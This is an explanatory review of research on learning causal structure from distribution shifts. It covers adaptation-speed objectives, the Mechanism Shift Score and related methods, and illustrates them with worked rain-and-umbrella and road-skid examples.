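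Averages can also hide a shift that harms only some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that looks for subgroups in which a model has become much worse, then for changes in a few variables that could explain the decline. The diagnosis can be useful, but because the method searches for sparse explanations, finding one is weak evidence of how common sparse shifts are.

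### Scanners and annotators

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) also examined individual mechanisms in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data on 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. Their graph separates how a scanner produces an image from how an annotator outlines the lesions in it. They measured performance by the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's.

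When the researchers trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, the annotation mechanism accounted for a loss of 7.4 percentage points on average and the scanner mechanism for 1.6. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, the scanner mechanism accounted for 6.5 points and the annotation mechanism for 2.6. In each experiment, the mechanism they meant to vary accounted for more of the loss.

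The variation was wide, however, with standard deviations of 8.9 points for the 7.4-point average and 9.1 for the 6.5-point one. The researchers attribute the smaller contributions to real differences that they could not remove, such as annotators having worked on different cases, and write that mechanisms "rarely shift in complete isolation". Estimation error could also produce this pattern. The researchers did not know the true contributions, so they could not check their estimates against them, and they recommend testing the method on simulated data.

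### Sparse shifts in social surveys

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* tries to infer the variables as well as the changes. It analyses 85,851 responses to 37 questions from the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, treating each country as an environment. It assumes that three hidden variables influence the answers and names them according to the questions each one influences most: economic hardship, demographics (mainly age and marital status) and cultural conservatism.

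The model initially favoured rare changes, giving each mechanism an average 10% chance of changing in each country. After fitting it, the researchers found only "mild sparsity", although many of the changes were small. Changes were evidently more common than the model had initially assumed. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis for differences between whole countries. But with only three mechanisms, it is hard to distinguish a few changes from many.

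Other assumptions affect the count. The model requires each hidden variable to influence answers in the same way everywhere, so if people in two countries understand a question about religion differently, the model has to treat this as a difference in the hidden variables or as noise. The researchers also ruled out very small changes, because in simulations the model otherwise inferred many that did not exist.

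The survey suggests that hardship and demographics influence conservatism, but these causal links cannot confirm the hypothesis, because their direction depends on assuming that shifts are sparse. When the researchers let every mechanism change in every country, they found the same three variables, but they explain that the causal order would then be arbitrary.

A good fit to the data does not establish whether shifts are localised either. In simulations where at most one of three mechanisms changed in each environment, the version without sparsity fitted the data better but recovered the true structure less accurately.

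### When the data pipeline is what changed

In a deployed system, the changed mechanism may be a piece of software. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a causal graph that covers both the outside world and the steps a company's software takes to turn raw records into predictions and decisions. If a scheduled job fails and fills a column with blanks, the mechanism that produces the column has changed. Engineers could apply Budhathoki and colleagues' method to this graph to find first the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component.

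Such a map is easier to draw than a graph of society, because people wrote the software and can inspect it. If the software is not at fault, engineers look for an explanation in the outside world, where hidden causes may prevent them from settling the question. The paper describes the approach and leaves testing to later work.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the source of a shift matters, using the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the program fails to match some users to their listening records and enters zeros instead, but those users are no more likely to leave than before.

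The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, without using new labels. When behaviour had changed, reweighting old examples to resemble the new data gave estimates with an average error of 0.01. When the matching had failed, the error was 0.16, larger than the 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed. The failure left many active users with zero recorded activity, which changed the relation between recorded activity and leaving. A two-part split like WhyShift's would therefore count this software fault as a changed relation.

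When a record fails to match the table of user profiles, it loses age, country and every other feature that comes from that table. These losses look like several separate changes unless the map includes the matching step.

In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, accounting for changes in both the population and the software usually gave the best estimates of performance. In the main tests, the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, which is often the hard part. They also followed the streaming model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a failed match affected many users, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. In week 8, performance dropped sharply as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

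## Can the speed of adaptation reveal cause and effect?

Budhathoki and colleagues' method needs a causal graph as input, but if the localised-change hypothesis is right, shifts might help to find that graph. A model with the right causal structure should have less to relearn after a change, so a researcher who doesn't know the structure could try several models and see which adapts fastest. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a learning method in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*.

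### Two models that fit equally well

The simplest case has two variables, A and B, each with N possible values, and A causes B. One model, A→B, stores P(A) and P(B | A). The other, B→A, stores P(B) and P(A | B). As with the two factorisations of rain and umbrellas, both fit data from a single distribution equally well, so we can't tell from such data which model is right.

Now suppose that P(A) changes. A distribution over N values has N − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The A→B model has to relearn only these. In the B→A model, P(B) changes and so does P(A | B), which has a separate distribution for each value of B. The total is

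(N − 1) + N(N − 1) = N² − 1

For N = 10, the A→B model must relearn 9 numbers and the B→A model 99. In the rain and umbrella example, N is 2, so the A→B model must relearn one number and the B→A model three.

The A→B model's advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If P(B | A) changes completely and P(A) stays the same, the A→B model has 90 numbers to relearn, while the B→A model still has 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller in this case.

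### Why unchanged mechanisms stay where they are

A learner doesn't know which mechanism has changed, so it has to let all of them adapt. Bengio and colleagues show that letting the unchanged mechanisms adapt does them little harm. Both models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter slightly to make the latest examples more probable.

Suppose a learner has correctly worked out that the neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days, and stores this as log-odds. A rainy day with an umbrella pushes the parameter up by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A rainy day without one pushes it down in proportion to 0.9. On average the pushes cancel:

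0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The wet season has more rainy days, but the neighbour still takes the umbrella on 90% of them, so the average push is still zero. The reverse model, however, has learned that it rains on 69% of umbrella days. In the wet season the true figure is 93%, so the average push is 0.93 − 0.69 = 0.24 and the parameter has to change.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. If a mechanism p with parameters θ already matches the data, the expected gradient of its log-probability is

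Σ p(v) × ∂ log p(v)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ p(v) = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is. This requires that the model has the right direct causes for the variable, that it learned the mechanism correctly in training, and that the mechanism has not changed. It also holds only on average. Individual days still push the parameter about, so a learner with very few examples will slightly damage what it already knew.

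### Ten thousand simulated changes

Bengio and colleagues tested whether the A→B model recovers faster by simulating 100 training distributions with N = 10 and making 100 random changes to P(A) in each, for a total of 10,000 runs. After every update, they measured how well each model predicted a large test set from the new distribution.

The A→B model typically adapted faster. Its lead was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then shrank, since both models reach the same accuracy with enough data. The evidence about causal direction therefore comes from training briefly on many new distributions, and training longer on any one of them adds little.

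### Learning the direction step by step

The method expresses its belief that A causes B as a probability

σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

where γ is an adjustable number. It starts at γ = 0, a belief of 50%, and then goes through a series of episodes, each with a new distribution.

In the inner loop of each episode, both models start from what they learned in training and adapt to a small sample, 20 examples in the main experiment. The method multiplies the probabilities that each model gives to the examples as it adapts, which yields two likelihoods, L(A→B) and L(B→A). A model that adapts quickly makes fewer bad predictions, so its likelihood is higher.

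The outer loop then adjusts γ to reduce the loss over the episode:

R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

Bengio and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss has a simple form,

∂R/∂γ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ)

where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A). The second term, σ(γ + Δ), is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the episode. Each update therefore moves the belief part of the way towards the Bayesian answer.

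Suppose γ = 0 and Δ = 2, which means the episode's data are about 7.4 times as probable under the A→B model as under the other. The current belief is σ(0) = 0.50 and the Bayesian answer is σ(2) = 0.88, so the gradient is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38. With a learning rate of 1, γ rises to 0.38 and the belief to 0.59. A second episode with the same Δ would raise the belief to 0.67.

In the experiments, the belief rose from 50% to almost 100% within 500 episodes for both N = 10 and N = 100. The method also found the right direction when B was a random curve of A plus noise, and when A and B were lists of normally distributed numbers related by a linear equation. A version with neural networks and a separate belief for each possible arrow needed only 50 to 100 episodes.

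These results are clear, but the conditions were favourable. Although the learner was not told what had changed, the researchers changed only the cause in all these experiments, which gives the A→B model its large advantage. The experiments also used hundreds of separate shifts in the same two variables, far more than most real datasets contain. The brain-scan study by Gordaliza and colleagues, for example, had four centres.

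### When the variables are hidden

So far the learner has observed A and B directly. Bengio and colleagues also tried a case in which it sees only two mixtures of them, X and Y, which they produced by rotating the pair (A, B) by 45 degrees.

The learner has an encoder, a function that turns X and Y into two new variables, in this case by another rotation with an adjustable angle. Two angles recover A and B, and they differ in which new variable is the cause. If the angle is off by 45 degrees, each new variable mixes A and B equally, and neither causal direction adapts faster than the other. The learner adjusted the angle and γ together to reduce the same loss, and over 1,000 rounds the angle settled at one of the two correct values.

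The experiment shows that adaptation speed can help to find the variables as well as the causal direction between them. But the learner had to find only one number, and the setup specified that there were two variables mixed by a rotation. Bengio and colleagues call this the simplest possible encoder. Recovering causes from the pixels of an image involves finding millions of numbers without such information.

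### Larger graphs and unknown interventions

With more variables, comparing every possible graph soon becomes impractical. *Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk, Bengio and colleagues, 2023; first version 2019) extends the approach by estimating a separate probability for each possible arrow. For 13 variables, that means 156 probabilities, far fewer than the number of possible graphs.

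Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the learner draws random graphs using the probability it currently assigns to each arrow. It uses data without interventions to train a small neural network for each variable, which predicts that variable from its direct causes in the drawn graph. In the second phase, the learner draws several graphs and scores them by how well they predict data from an intervention. It then raises the probability of arrows that appear in the better graphs.

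Ke and colleagues assume that the graph that best predicts unseen interventions is most likely to be the true one. Unlike the original method, theirs doesn't measure the speed of adaptation, because the mechanisms don't adapt to the new data before scoring.

The learner has to guess which variable the intervention changed. It picks the one whose predictions have worsened most and leaves that variable's score out of the total. The umbrella example shows why this helps. If the weather changes, the learner ignores its errors about rain, and the causal model still predicts umbrellas correctly. If the neighbour's habits change, the learner ignores its errors about umbrellas, and the causal model still predicts rain correctly. The reverse model makes errors in both cases, because it predicts umbrellas without using the weather and predicts rain from umbrellas.

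The guess was correct 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Results were close to those of a learner that knew the true target. Performance fell sharply, even with three variables, when the learner instead guessed at random or scored every variable, including the changed one.

The method recovered almost all of the simulated graphs of 3 to 13 variables perfectly. On the hardest, with 13 variables and every pair connected, it made 7 errors among 78 arrows. It also recovered a standard eight-variable network without error and made 6 errors on an 11-variable network of proteins, where the next best method that finished made 17. Given part of a 48-variable network, it found 45 of the 50 missing arrows.

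Ke and colleagues describe the standard networks as real-world datasets, but they simulated the interventions, changing one variable at a time. The tests therefore show that the method works when shifts are as localised as hypothesised, but not whether real shifts are that localised. There was also no proof that the method would find the right graph, a gap that *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* identifies and aims to fill. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* later gave such a guarantee for a related method, provided researchers can intervene on every variable.

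Some recent work keeps the two loops. *MetaCaDI* (2025) trains across many tasks with unknown interventions, then adapts only the task-specific parameters on a new task. It freezes the shared parameters because they could easily overfit the few new examples.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) identified a gap in the argument that the causal model adapts faster because it has fewer parameters to relearn. Standard results on gradient descent with one fresh example at a time usually depend on how far the parameters have to move rather than how many have to change.

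For two variables with K possible values each, the researchers show that after T steps the expected mismatch between the model and the new distribution is at most

(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

Here c sets the size of the steps and B limits the size of the gradients. Both can be the same for the two models. The models differ in δ, the squared distance between the starting parameters and the nearest ones that fit the new distribution. The formula gives only an upper limit on the mismatch, so Le Priol and colleagues ran simulations to check it and found that models that started closer did tend to adapt faster.

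The umbrella example shows how distance and counting can give different answers. The table gives each probability p as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Both changes start from the dry season. In the first, the wet season arrives. In the second, the weather stays dry but the neighbour starts ignoring it and carries an umbrella on 10% of all days.

| Model | Quantity | Dry season | Wet season | Neighbour ignores weather |
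|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(rain) | −1.39 | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| Causal | P(umbrella given rain) | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Causal | P(umbrella given no rain) | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Causal | **Squared distance** | | **3.2** | **19.3** |
| Reverse | P(umbrella) | −1.05 | 0.32 | −2.20 |
| Reverse | P(rain given umbrella) | 0.81 | 2.60 | −1.39 |
| Reverse | P(rain given no umbrella) | −3.58 | −1.79 | −1.39 |
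| Reverse | **Squared distance** | | **8.3** | **11.0** |

After either change, the causal model must relearn one number and the reverse model must relearn three. The causal model is much closer to its new optimum when the weather changes, but the reverse model is closer to its own when the neighbour changes, even though all three of its numbers are wrong.

Le Priol and colleagues prove that the first result holds in general, in that after a change to the cause, the reverse model's squared distance is at least K times the causal model's. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of rain given an umbrella are the ordinary log-odds of rain plus a term for the strength of the evidence, which depends only on the neighbour's habits. So when the log-odds of rain rise by 1.79, the log-odds given an umbrella and given no umbrella each rise by 1.79. The reverse model therefore needs the same adjustment once for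 each value of the effect, as well as a change to P(umbrella).

### When the effect changes

The causal model has no similar guarantee when the effect changes. Le Priol and colleagues analyse interventions that cut the link between the variables, so that the effect follows a new distribution regardless of the cause. The causal model is closer only if the new distribution falls within a region whose position and size depend on the original mechanisms. In the umbrella example, it is closer if the indifferent neighbour carries an umbrella on between 39% and 93% of days, and the reverse model is closer outside that range.

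At 10%, the causal model has to change a single parameter by a large amount, and it learns about this parameter only on rainy days, which are one day in five. The reverse model spreads the correction over three parameters and learns something about P(umbrella) every day. With small steps of equal size, the reverse model's loss at first falls about twice as fast.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers ran simulations with K = 20, using 100 random starting distributions for each setting and comparing the models after 100 examples. They generated the starting distributions in two ways. The "dense" method, which Bengio and colleagues also used, draws every probability table uniformly at random. The "sparse" method concentrates each value's effects on a few outcomes and treats the two variables symmetrically.

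| What changed | Dense distributions | Sparse distributions |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | causal model much faster | causal model slightly faster |
| The effect | reverse model faster | no consistent difference |
| Five changes of each kind, averaged | causal model faster | no consistent difference |

With dense distributions, the causal model did better in the balanced comparison because its advantage after changes to the cause was larger than its disadvantage after changes to the effect. With sparse distributions, changes to the effect produced errors about ten times as large, which outweighed the model's small advantage after changes to the cause.

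The favourable column is also the easier test. With dense distributions, the effect averages over many random tables, so its values tend to be more evenly spread than the cause's. A simple rule that calls the more evenly spread variable the effect can therefore find the direction from one dataset, without any shift. Le Priol and colleagues report that at K = 10 this rule is wrong only about once in a thousand cases. So Bengio and colleagues' simulated pairs with ten values contained a strong clue to the direction before anything changed. Their method didn't use this rule, but its success on such data is weak evidence that it would work on pairs without the clue.

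The difference between the models was smaller for normally distributed variables. The causal model adapted slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models were equally fast after changes to the effect.

Adding a third variable doesn't remove the problem. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. It again finds that the causal model has an advantage of at least K after a change to the cause, but that neither model is guaranteed to adapt faster after a change to the effect. If only the proportion of people in each group changes, both models adapt equally fast, so their speeds can't be used to infer the causal direction.

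Causal structure can still help a learner adapt once the learner has it. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, compared models that predict each variable only from its direct causes with models without this restriction. When data were scarce, the causal models did better both before seeing any new examples and after seeing a few. A moderate average advantage is enough to make a structure worth having. Using adaptation speed to discover the structure is harder, because the method fails if the wrong model adapts faster too often.

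### What the outer loop learns from conflicting episodes

The outer loop favours whichever model predicts better during adaptation, whatever the reason. If most changes are to the cause, this will usually be the causal model. If most are to the effect, the method can assign a high probability to the wrong direction, and more episodes will only raise that probability.

Suppose an episode gives Δ = 2 when the cause has changed and Δ = −1 when the effect has changed. The belief that A causes B stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward updates balance. If up to about a third of the changes are to the effect, the belief still goes to 100%. If half are, it settles at 71%. If 80% are, it settles at 19%, so the method favours B as the cause.

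Bengio and colleagues state that the belief always ends at 0% or 100%, depending on which model has the higher average log-likelihood. The half-and-half case is a counterexample, because the average Δ is 0.5 but the belief stays at 71%. Their experiments changed only the cause, so they would not have revealed this. An intermediate belief after many episodes might therefore be a useful warning that the shifts are of different kinds.

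A later simulation study, *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025), also found that the result depends on the kind of shift. The causal direction the method inferred changed as the researchers varied the bias in the interventions.

How often real changes affect the cause depends on the pair of variables. Nobody can change the weather to see what happens to umbrellas, but many things can change a neighbour's habits. However, if the cause is the result of a long chain of earlier events, a change anywhere in the chain acts as a change to the cause. A researcher who doesn't know the graph can't easily tell which situation applies. Le Priol and colleagues suggest inferring what the intervention was, as Ke and colleagues do, and leave open whether picking the model that adapts fastest is ever useful in practice.

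### Measuring the change directly

Timing adaptation is an indirect way to find out whether a mechanism has changed. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, propose measuring the change itself. If A causes B and only P(A) has changed, a model of P(B | A) from the old data should still work on the new data, while a model of P(A | B) usually should not. Their method trains both, lets neither adapt, and records how much each one's loss rises. The score is

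S = (rise in loss when predicting A from B) − (rise in loss when predicting B from A)

A positive score indicates that A causes B.

In Bengio and colleagues' setting with N = 10, this method identified the right direction in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, while the adaptation method needed 33. Li and colleagues also built a case in which the causal model adapts more slowly even though only the cause has changed, because P(A) has a complicated internal structure that is hard to relearn. Adaptation speed gave the wrong direction in this case, but the direct score, which does not use P(A), was correct.

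The researchers also tested the method on real measurements of altitude and temperature, and it chose the right causal direction in all 1,000 runs. With the data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, adding noise of the same size reduced this to 96%, and noise five times as large reduced it to 64%. They created the shift themselves by putting mostly high places in one dataset and mostly low places in the other, which guarantees that the change is in the cause, altitude.

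The score can fail even then. In one of the paper's examples, A has two values and its distribution changes from 40/60 to 20/80. This makes A easier to guess, which hides the change in P(A | B), and the score is −0.086. Comparing the old and new conditional distributions directly would give the right answer, but the researchers would have to estimate the new ones from the new data.

A more serious limit is that Li and colleagues' method, like the one it improves on, assumes P(B | A) stays the same. If only the effect's mechanism, P(B | A), changes, comparing the conditional distributions favours the wrong direction. The total change in the joint distribution is the same under either factorisation. The causal one assigns all of it to P(B | A), while the reverse one assigns some of it to P(B), so P(A | B) appears to change less. When the neighbour starts to ignore the weather, for example,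 the change in P(umbrella | rain) accounts for the whole shift, but the change in P(rain | umbrella) accounts for only 77% of it. Counting all the distributions that changed, including P(A) and P(B), would still favour the causal direction, because only one changes in the causal factorisation and two change in the reverse.

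## How can shifts between datasets identify a causal graph?

Counting the distributions that changed gives the right causal direction between rain and umbrellas, and researchers have extended this idea to graphs with more variables. They need data from at least two environments, because a single dataset usually fits several causal graphs equally well.

### What a single dataset leaves open

Suppose a city keeps daily records of rain, wet roads and skidding cars. Rain makes roads wet and wet roads make cars skid, so the true graph is the chain rain → wet roads → skids. Cars skid more often on rainy days, but among days with wet roads, skids are equally common whether the water came from rain or a burst pipe. Rain and skids are therefore associated overall, but independent among days with the same road conditions.

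The fork rain ← wet roads → skids and the reversed chain rain ← wet roads ← skids imply the same pattern as the true chain. The three graphs form an *equivalence class*, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The only other way to draw the two arrows is rain → wet roads ← skids, which makes wet roads a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. In that graph, rain and skids would be independent overall but associated among days with wet roads, because a wet road without rain would need another cause. The city's records can rule out the collider but not the fork or the reversed chain.

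The choice matters to anyone who wants to act on the graph. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives a linear version of the chain:

Y = bX + noise, W = cY + noise

If the noise is normally distributed, the fork and the reversed chain fit the data as well as the true chain, however much data there is. But with b = 2 and c = 3, raising X by one unit raises W by six units if the chain is correct, and doesn't change W if either of the other graphs is correct.

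Some methods identify more of the causal graph from one dataset by making stronger assumptions about the data. LiNGAM, which Ni reviews, assumes linear relations and non-Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, regressing the effect on the cause leaves errors that are independent of the cause, whereas regressing the cause on the effect leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the effect but still depend on it. Shifts between environments can reveal causal directions without such assumptions.

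### Adding the environment to the graph

To use shifts, researchers pool the datasets and add a variable E that records which environment each row came from. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism differs between environments. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that E need not be a real cause. For example, a hospital's name does not cause illness, but it can stand in for whatever differs between hospitals.

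Researchers can then use an ordinary independence test to check whether a mechanism has shifted, as Budhathoki and colleagues do. Because arrows only leave E, E also provides a fixed starting point for working out the directions of the other arrows.

Perry and colleagues use such a graph to prove their two-variable result. If either true mechanism changes, both factors of the reversed factorisation change.

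Suppose first that the weather changes, so the graph is E → rain → umbrella. P(umbrella) changes because umbrella use depends on rain. P(rain | umbrella) changes because E acts directly on rain, and conditioning on umbrella use cannot block that arrow.

Suppose instead that the neighbour's habits change, so the graph is E → umbrella ← rain. P(umbrella) changes directly, and P(rain | umbrella) changes because the umbrella is a collider. Before the neighbour bought a raincoat, going out without an umbrella was strong evidence of a dry day. Afterwards it is weaker evidence, so the probability of rain given no umbrella rises even though the weather has not changed.

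Counting changes therefore gives the right direction whichever of the two mechanisms has changed, which adaptation speed does not guarantee. If both have changed, each factorisation has two changes, so the counts are equal and don't indicate a direction.

The proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that no dependence in the graph disappears through exact cancellation. Suppose that in the dry season the neighbour starts carrying the umbrella on 50% of rainy days instead of 90%, and on 20% of dry days instead of 10%. Overall umbrella use is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, as before. Only P(rain | umbrella) changes in the reversed factorisation, so each direction has one change and the method cannot distinguish them. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely, but near-cancellation is indistinguishable from it in a small dataset.

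### The Mechanism Shift Score

For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues propose the *Mechanism Shift Score*. A researcher first uses a standard method to find the equivalence class and lists the graphs in it. Each graph gives every variable a set of direct causes, and so a conditional distribution to check. The researcher tests which of these distributions differ between each pair of environments e and e′, and adds up the differences:

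MSS(G) = Σ₍ₑ﹤ₑ′₎ Σⱼ 1[Pᵉ(Xⱼ | causes of Xⱼ in G) ≠ Pᵉ′(Xⱼ | causes of Xⱼ in G)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two distributions differ and 0 if they do not. The graph with the lowest total wins.

In the city example, X1 is rain, X2 is wet roads and X3 is skids, and the data come from two years that differ only in how often it rains.

| Graph | Distributions to compare | Which ones change | Score |
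|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X1→X2→X3 | P(X1), P(X2 given X1), P(X3 given X2) | P(X1) | 1 |
| Fork X1←X2→X3 | P(X2), P(X1 given X2), P(X3 given X2) | P(X2), P(X1 given X2) | 2 |
| Reversed chain X1←X2←X3 | P(X3), P(X2 given X3), P(X1 given X2) | all three | 3 |

The fork has two changes because more rain makes wet roads more common and also makes rain a more likely explanation for any given wet road. P(X3 | X2) stays the same because cars skid on wet roads as often as before. The reversed chain does not include P(X3 | X2), so all of its distributions change.

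The true graph can never score higher than a rival. When a variable's mechanism changes, E has a direct arrow to that variable, so its distribution changes whatever other variables we condition on. Every change that adds to the true graph's score therefore also adds to the rival's.

But another graph can tie with it. If two years differ only in the quality of car tyres, which affects how often cars skid on wet roads, the chain and the fork both score 1 and the reversed chain scores 2. Data from more years that differ only in tyre quality would never break the tie. Ni similarly notes that repeating an uninformative intervention in an experiment may leave the causal directions unresolved.

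### Why comparing pairs works better than pooling

A researcher could instead pool all the environments and check which distributions vary across them. Suppose the city has records from an ordinary year, a rainy year, a year with better drainage and a year with better tyres. Each unusual year differs from the ordinary one in a single mechanism, but in the pooled data all three mechanisms vary.

| Years compared | Mechanisms that differ | Chain | Fork | Reversed chain |
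|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and rainy | rain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary and drainage | roads | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary and tyres | skids | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rainy and drainage | rain, roads | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rainy and tyres | rain, skids | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Drainage and tyres | roads, skids | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total over pairs** | | **9** | **13** | **17** |
| **All four pooled** | rain, roads, skids | **3** | **3** | **3** |

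Comparing environments in pairs singles out one graph, while pooling them leaves three graphs tied. Adding environments makes pooling worse, because each new one is another chance for some mechanism to differ.

Perry and colleagues prove that with enough environments the true graph almost certainly becomes the only winner, provided that every mechanism has some chance of changing and some chance of staying the same. If each mechanism differs between any two environments with the same probability ρ, their bound simplifies to

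P(only the true graph wins) ≥ 1 − K × [1 − ρ(1 − ρ)]^⌊n/2⌋

where K is the number of graphs in the equivalence class and n the number of environments. The product ρ(1 − ρ) is the chance that one mechanism changes while a neighbouring one stays the same, which is what exposes a wrong arrow.

For a class of three graphs and ρ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success with 30 environments. For ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9, it takes 88 environments. These numbers are pessimistic because the proof uses only pairs that share no environment, which is 15 of the 435 possible pairs among 30 environments. Even so, they show that the method benefits from a mixture of changed and unchanged mechanisms. Very sparse shifts increase the number of environments needed as much as very dense ones do, so the method's success is not evidence for the strongest version of the localised-change hypothesis.

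### Simulations and protein data

Simulations by Perry and colleagues agree with the theory. They generated random graphs with six variables and changed half of the mechanisms in each environment. They then tested both approaches using perfect knowledge of which distributions differed. Comparing pairs of environments recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments, while pooling recovered only the equivalence class.

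When real statistical tests were run on 500 samples per environment, one that assumes linear relations did noticeably worse than a more flexible kernel test. Pooling left many arrows undirected but was usually right about the ones it directed. Comparing pairs directed more arrows but made somewhat more mistakes when samples were small.

Perry and colleagues also applied the score to data on 11 proteins in human immune cells, measured in nine experimental conditions with roughly 700 to 900 cells each. Earlier researchers had proposed a network with 17 arrows. Perry and colleagues kept its links, removed the directions and used the score to infer them. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the proposed network.

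Some of the mismatches may be errors in the proposed network. Biologists believe that two of the proteins influence each other in a loop, which no graph of this kind can represent. Several other methods also reverse the arrow between the proteins Raf and Mek. But one arrow, from P38 to PKA, contradicts all the other approaches that Perry and colleagues consulted.

The average of 8.9 changes per pair of conditions gives a ρ of roughly 0.81, and at that rate the bound guarantees nothing with only nine environments. The test was also easier than a full search because the researchers started from the known links.

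### Earlier methods

Tian and Pearl's *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013; first published at a conference in 2001) proposed learning causal structure from local, spontaneous changes in the process that generates the data. Like Li and colleagues' later score, the method relies on P(effect | cause) staying the same when the cause's mechanism changes. According to Perry and colleagues, it infers the causal order from which variables' overall distributions change after a single intervention. In the city example, a change in rainfall alters how often rain, wet roads and skids occur. Better drainage affects only wet roads and skids, and better tyres affect only skids.

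Huang and colleagues' method drops the usual restrictions on the shape of the relations and accepts a time index in place of E, so it can track mechanisms that drift gradually. It first pools the data to find which variables are directly linked and which mechanisms change. If only one of two linked variables has a changed mechanism, E determines the direction of the arrow between them, as it did for rain and umbrellas.

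If both mechanisms change, Huang and colleagues use the principle of independent mechanisms. Over many seasons, the weather and the neighbour's habits should vary independently. But P(umbrella) and P(rain | umbrella) each depend on both, so they tend to vary together. For instance, both rose when the wet season arrived. The method measures this dependence for each causal direction and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. It can therefore learn from environments where the Mechanism Shift Score would be tied, but it needs enough of them to measure a dependence. Huang and colleagues call this way of choosing a direction heuristic.

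Other methods ask for less than a full graph. Invariant causal prediction, for example, looks only for the direct causes of one chosen variable.

### What the methods assume

Besides faithfulness, Perry and colleagues assume that any hidden common cause stays constant within each environment. In the city example, E would account for a speed limit that lasts all year, but unrecorded temperature would be a problem because it varies from day to day and can affect both the roads and the skids. All the environments must also share one graph without feedback loops, and the data must already be sorted into environments.

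The tests for change must also be reliable. In one simulation with two variables, the tests were too weak to detect changes in P(effect | cause). The method therefore found the right direction even when both mechanisms had changed, although a perfect test would have produced a tie. Missed changes happened to help there, but they could equally hide evidence against a wrong graph.

Perry and colleagues also tried a "soft" score, which replaces each yes-or-no result with 1 minus the test's p-value. It almost always has a single winner, so it directs more arrows. But more of them are wrong, because random variation in the p-values can break a tie that the data do not resolve.

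For linear systems, BACKSHIFT, which Ni describes, can tolerate some hidden common causes. It subtracts the covariances in one environment from those in another, which cancels the influence of the hidden causes if that influence is the same in both. Suppose that B = 2A + noise, that a hidden variable also affects both A and B, and that an outside disturbance adds 3 to the variance of A. The covariance of A and B then rises by 6, and the ratio 6/3 recovers the coefficient 2, however strongly the hidden variable affects A and B.

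One such shift does not reveal the direction, since a disturbance to B in a system where A = 0.5B + noise would produce the same three numbers. A second environment in which only B's variance rises would show that A causes B, because if B caused A, A's variance would have to rise too. The method fails if the coefficients or the hidden influences change.

### Detecting hidden causes and selection

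Nanavati and colleagues turned their analysis of hidden causes and hidden selection into an algorithm called STRUBI. Given a causal graph, it finds the groups of variables that shift together. It then has to decide whether a hidden common cause or a selection rule is behind each group. For this it calculates the group's coverage:

coverage = variables in the group / variables in the group and all their ancestors

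Suppose five variables form a chain. A change in a selection rule based on the last variable shifts all five, so the coverage is 1. A change in a hidden common cause of the last two shifts only those two, so the coverage is 2/5. STRUBI infers selection if the coverage is at least 0.6. In a chain of three variables, however, a change in a hidden common cause of the last two would give a coverage of 2/3, so STRUBI would wrongly infer selection.

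In simulations with 3 to 13 variables, STRUBI classified every case correctly when the researchers specified which observed mechanisms had changed. When it estimated the changes itself, it made errors but still did much better than the rival methods. It did about as well with a graph learned from the data as with the true one.

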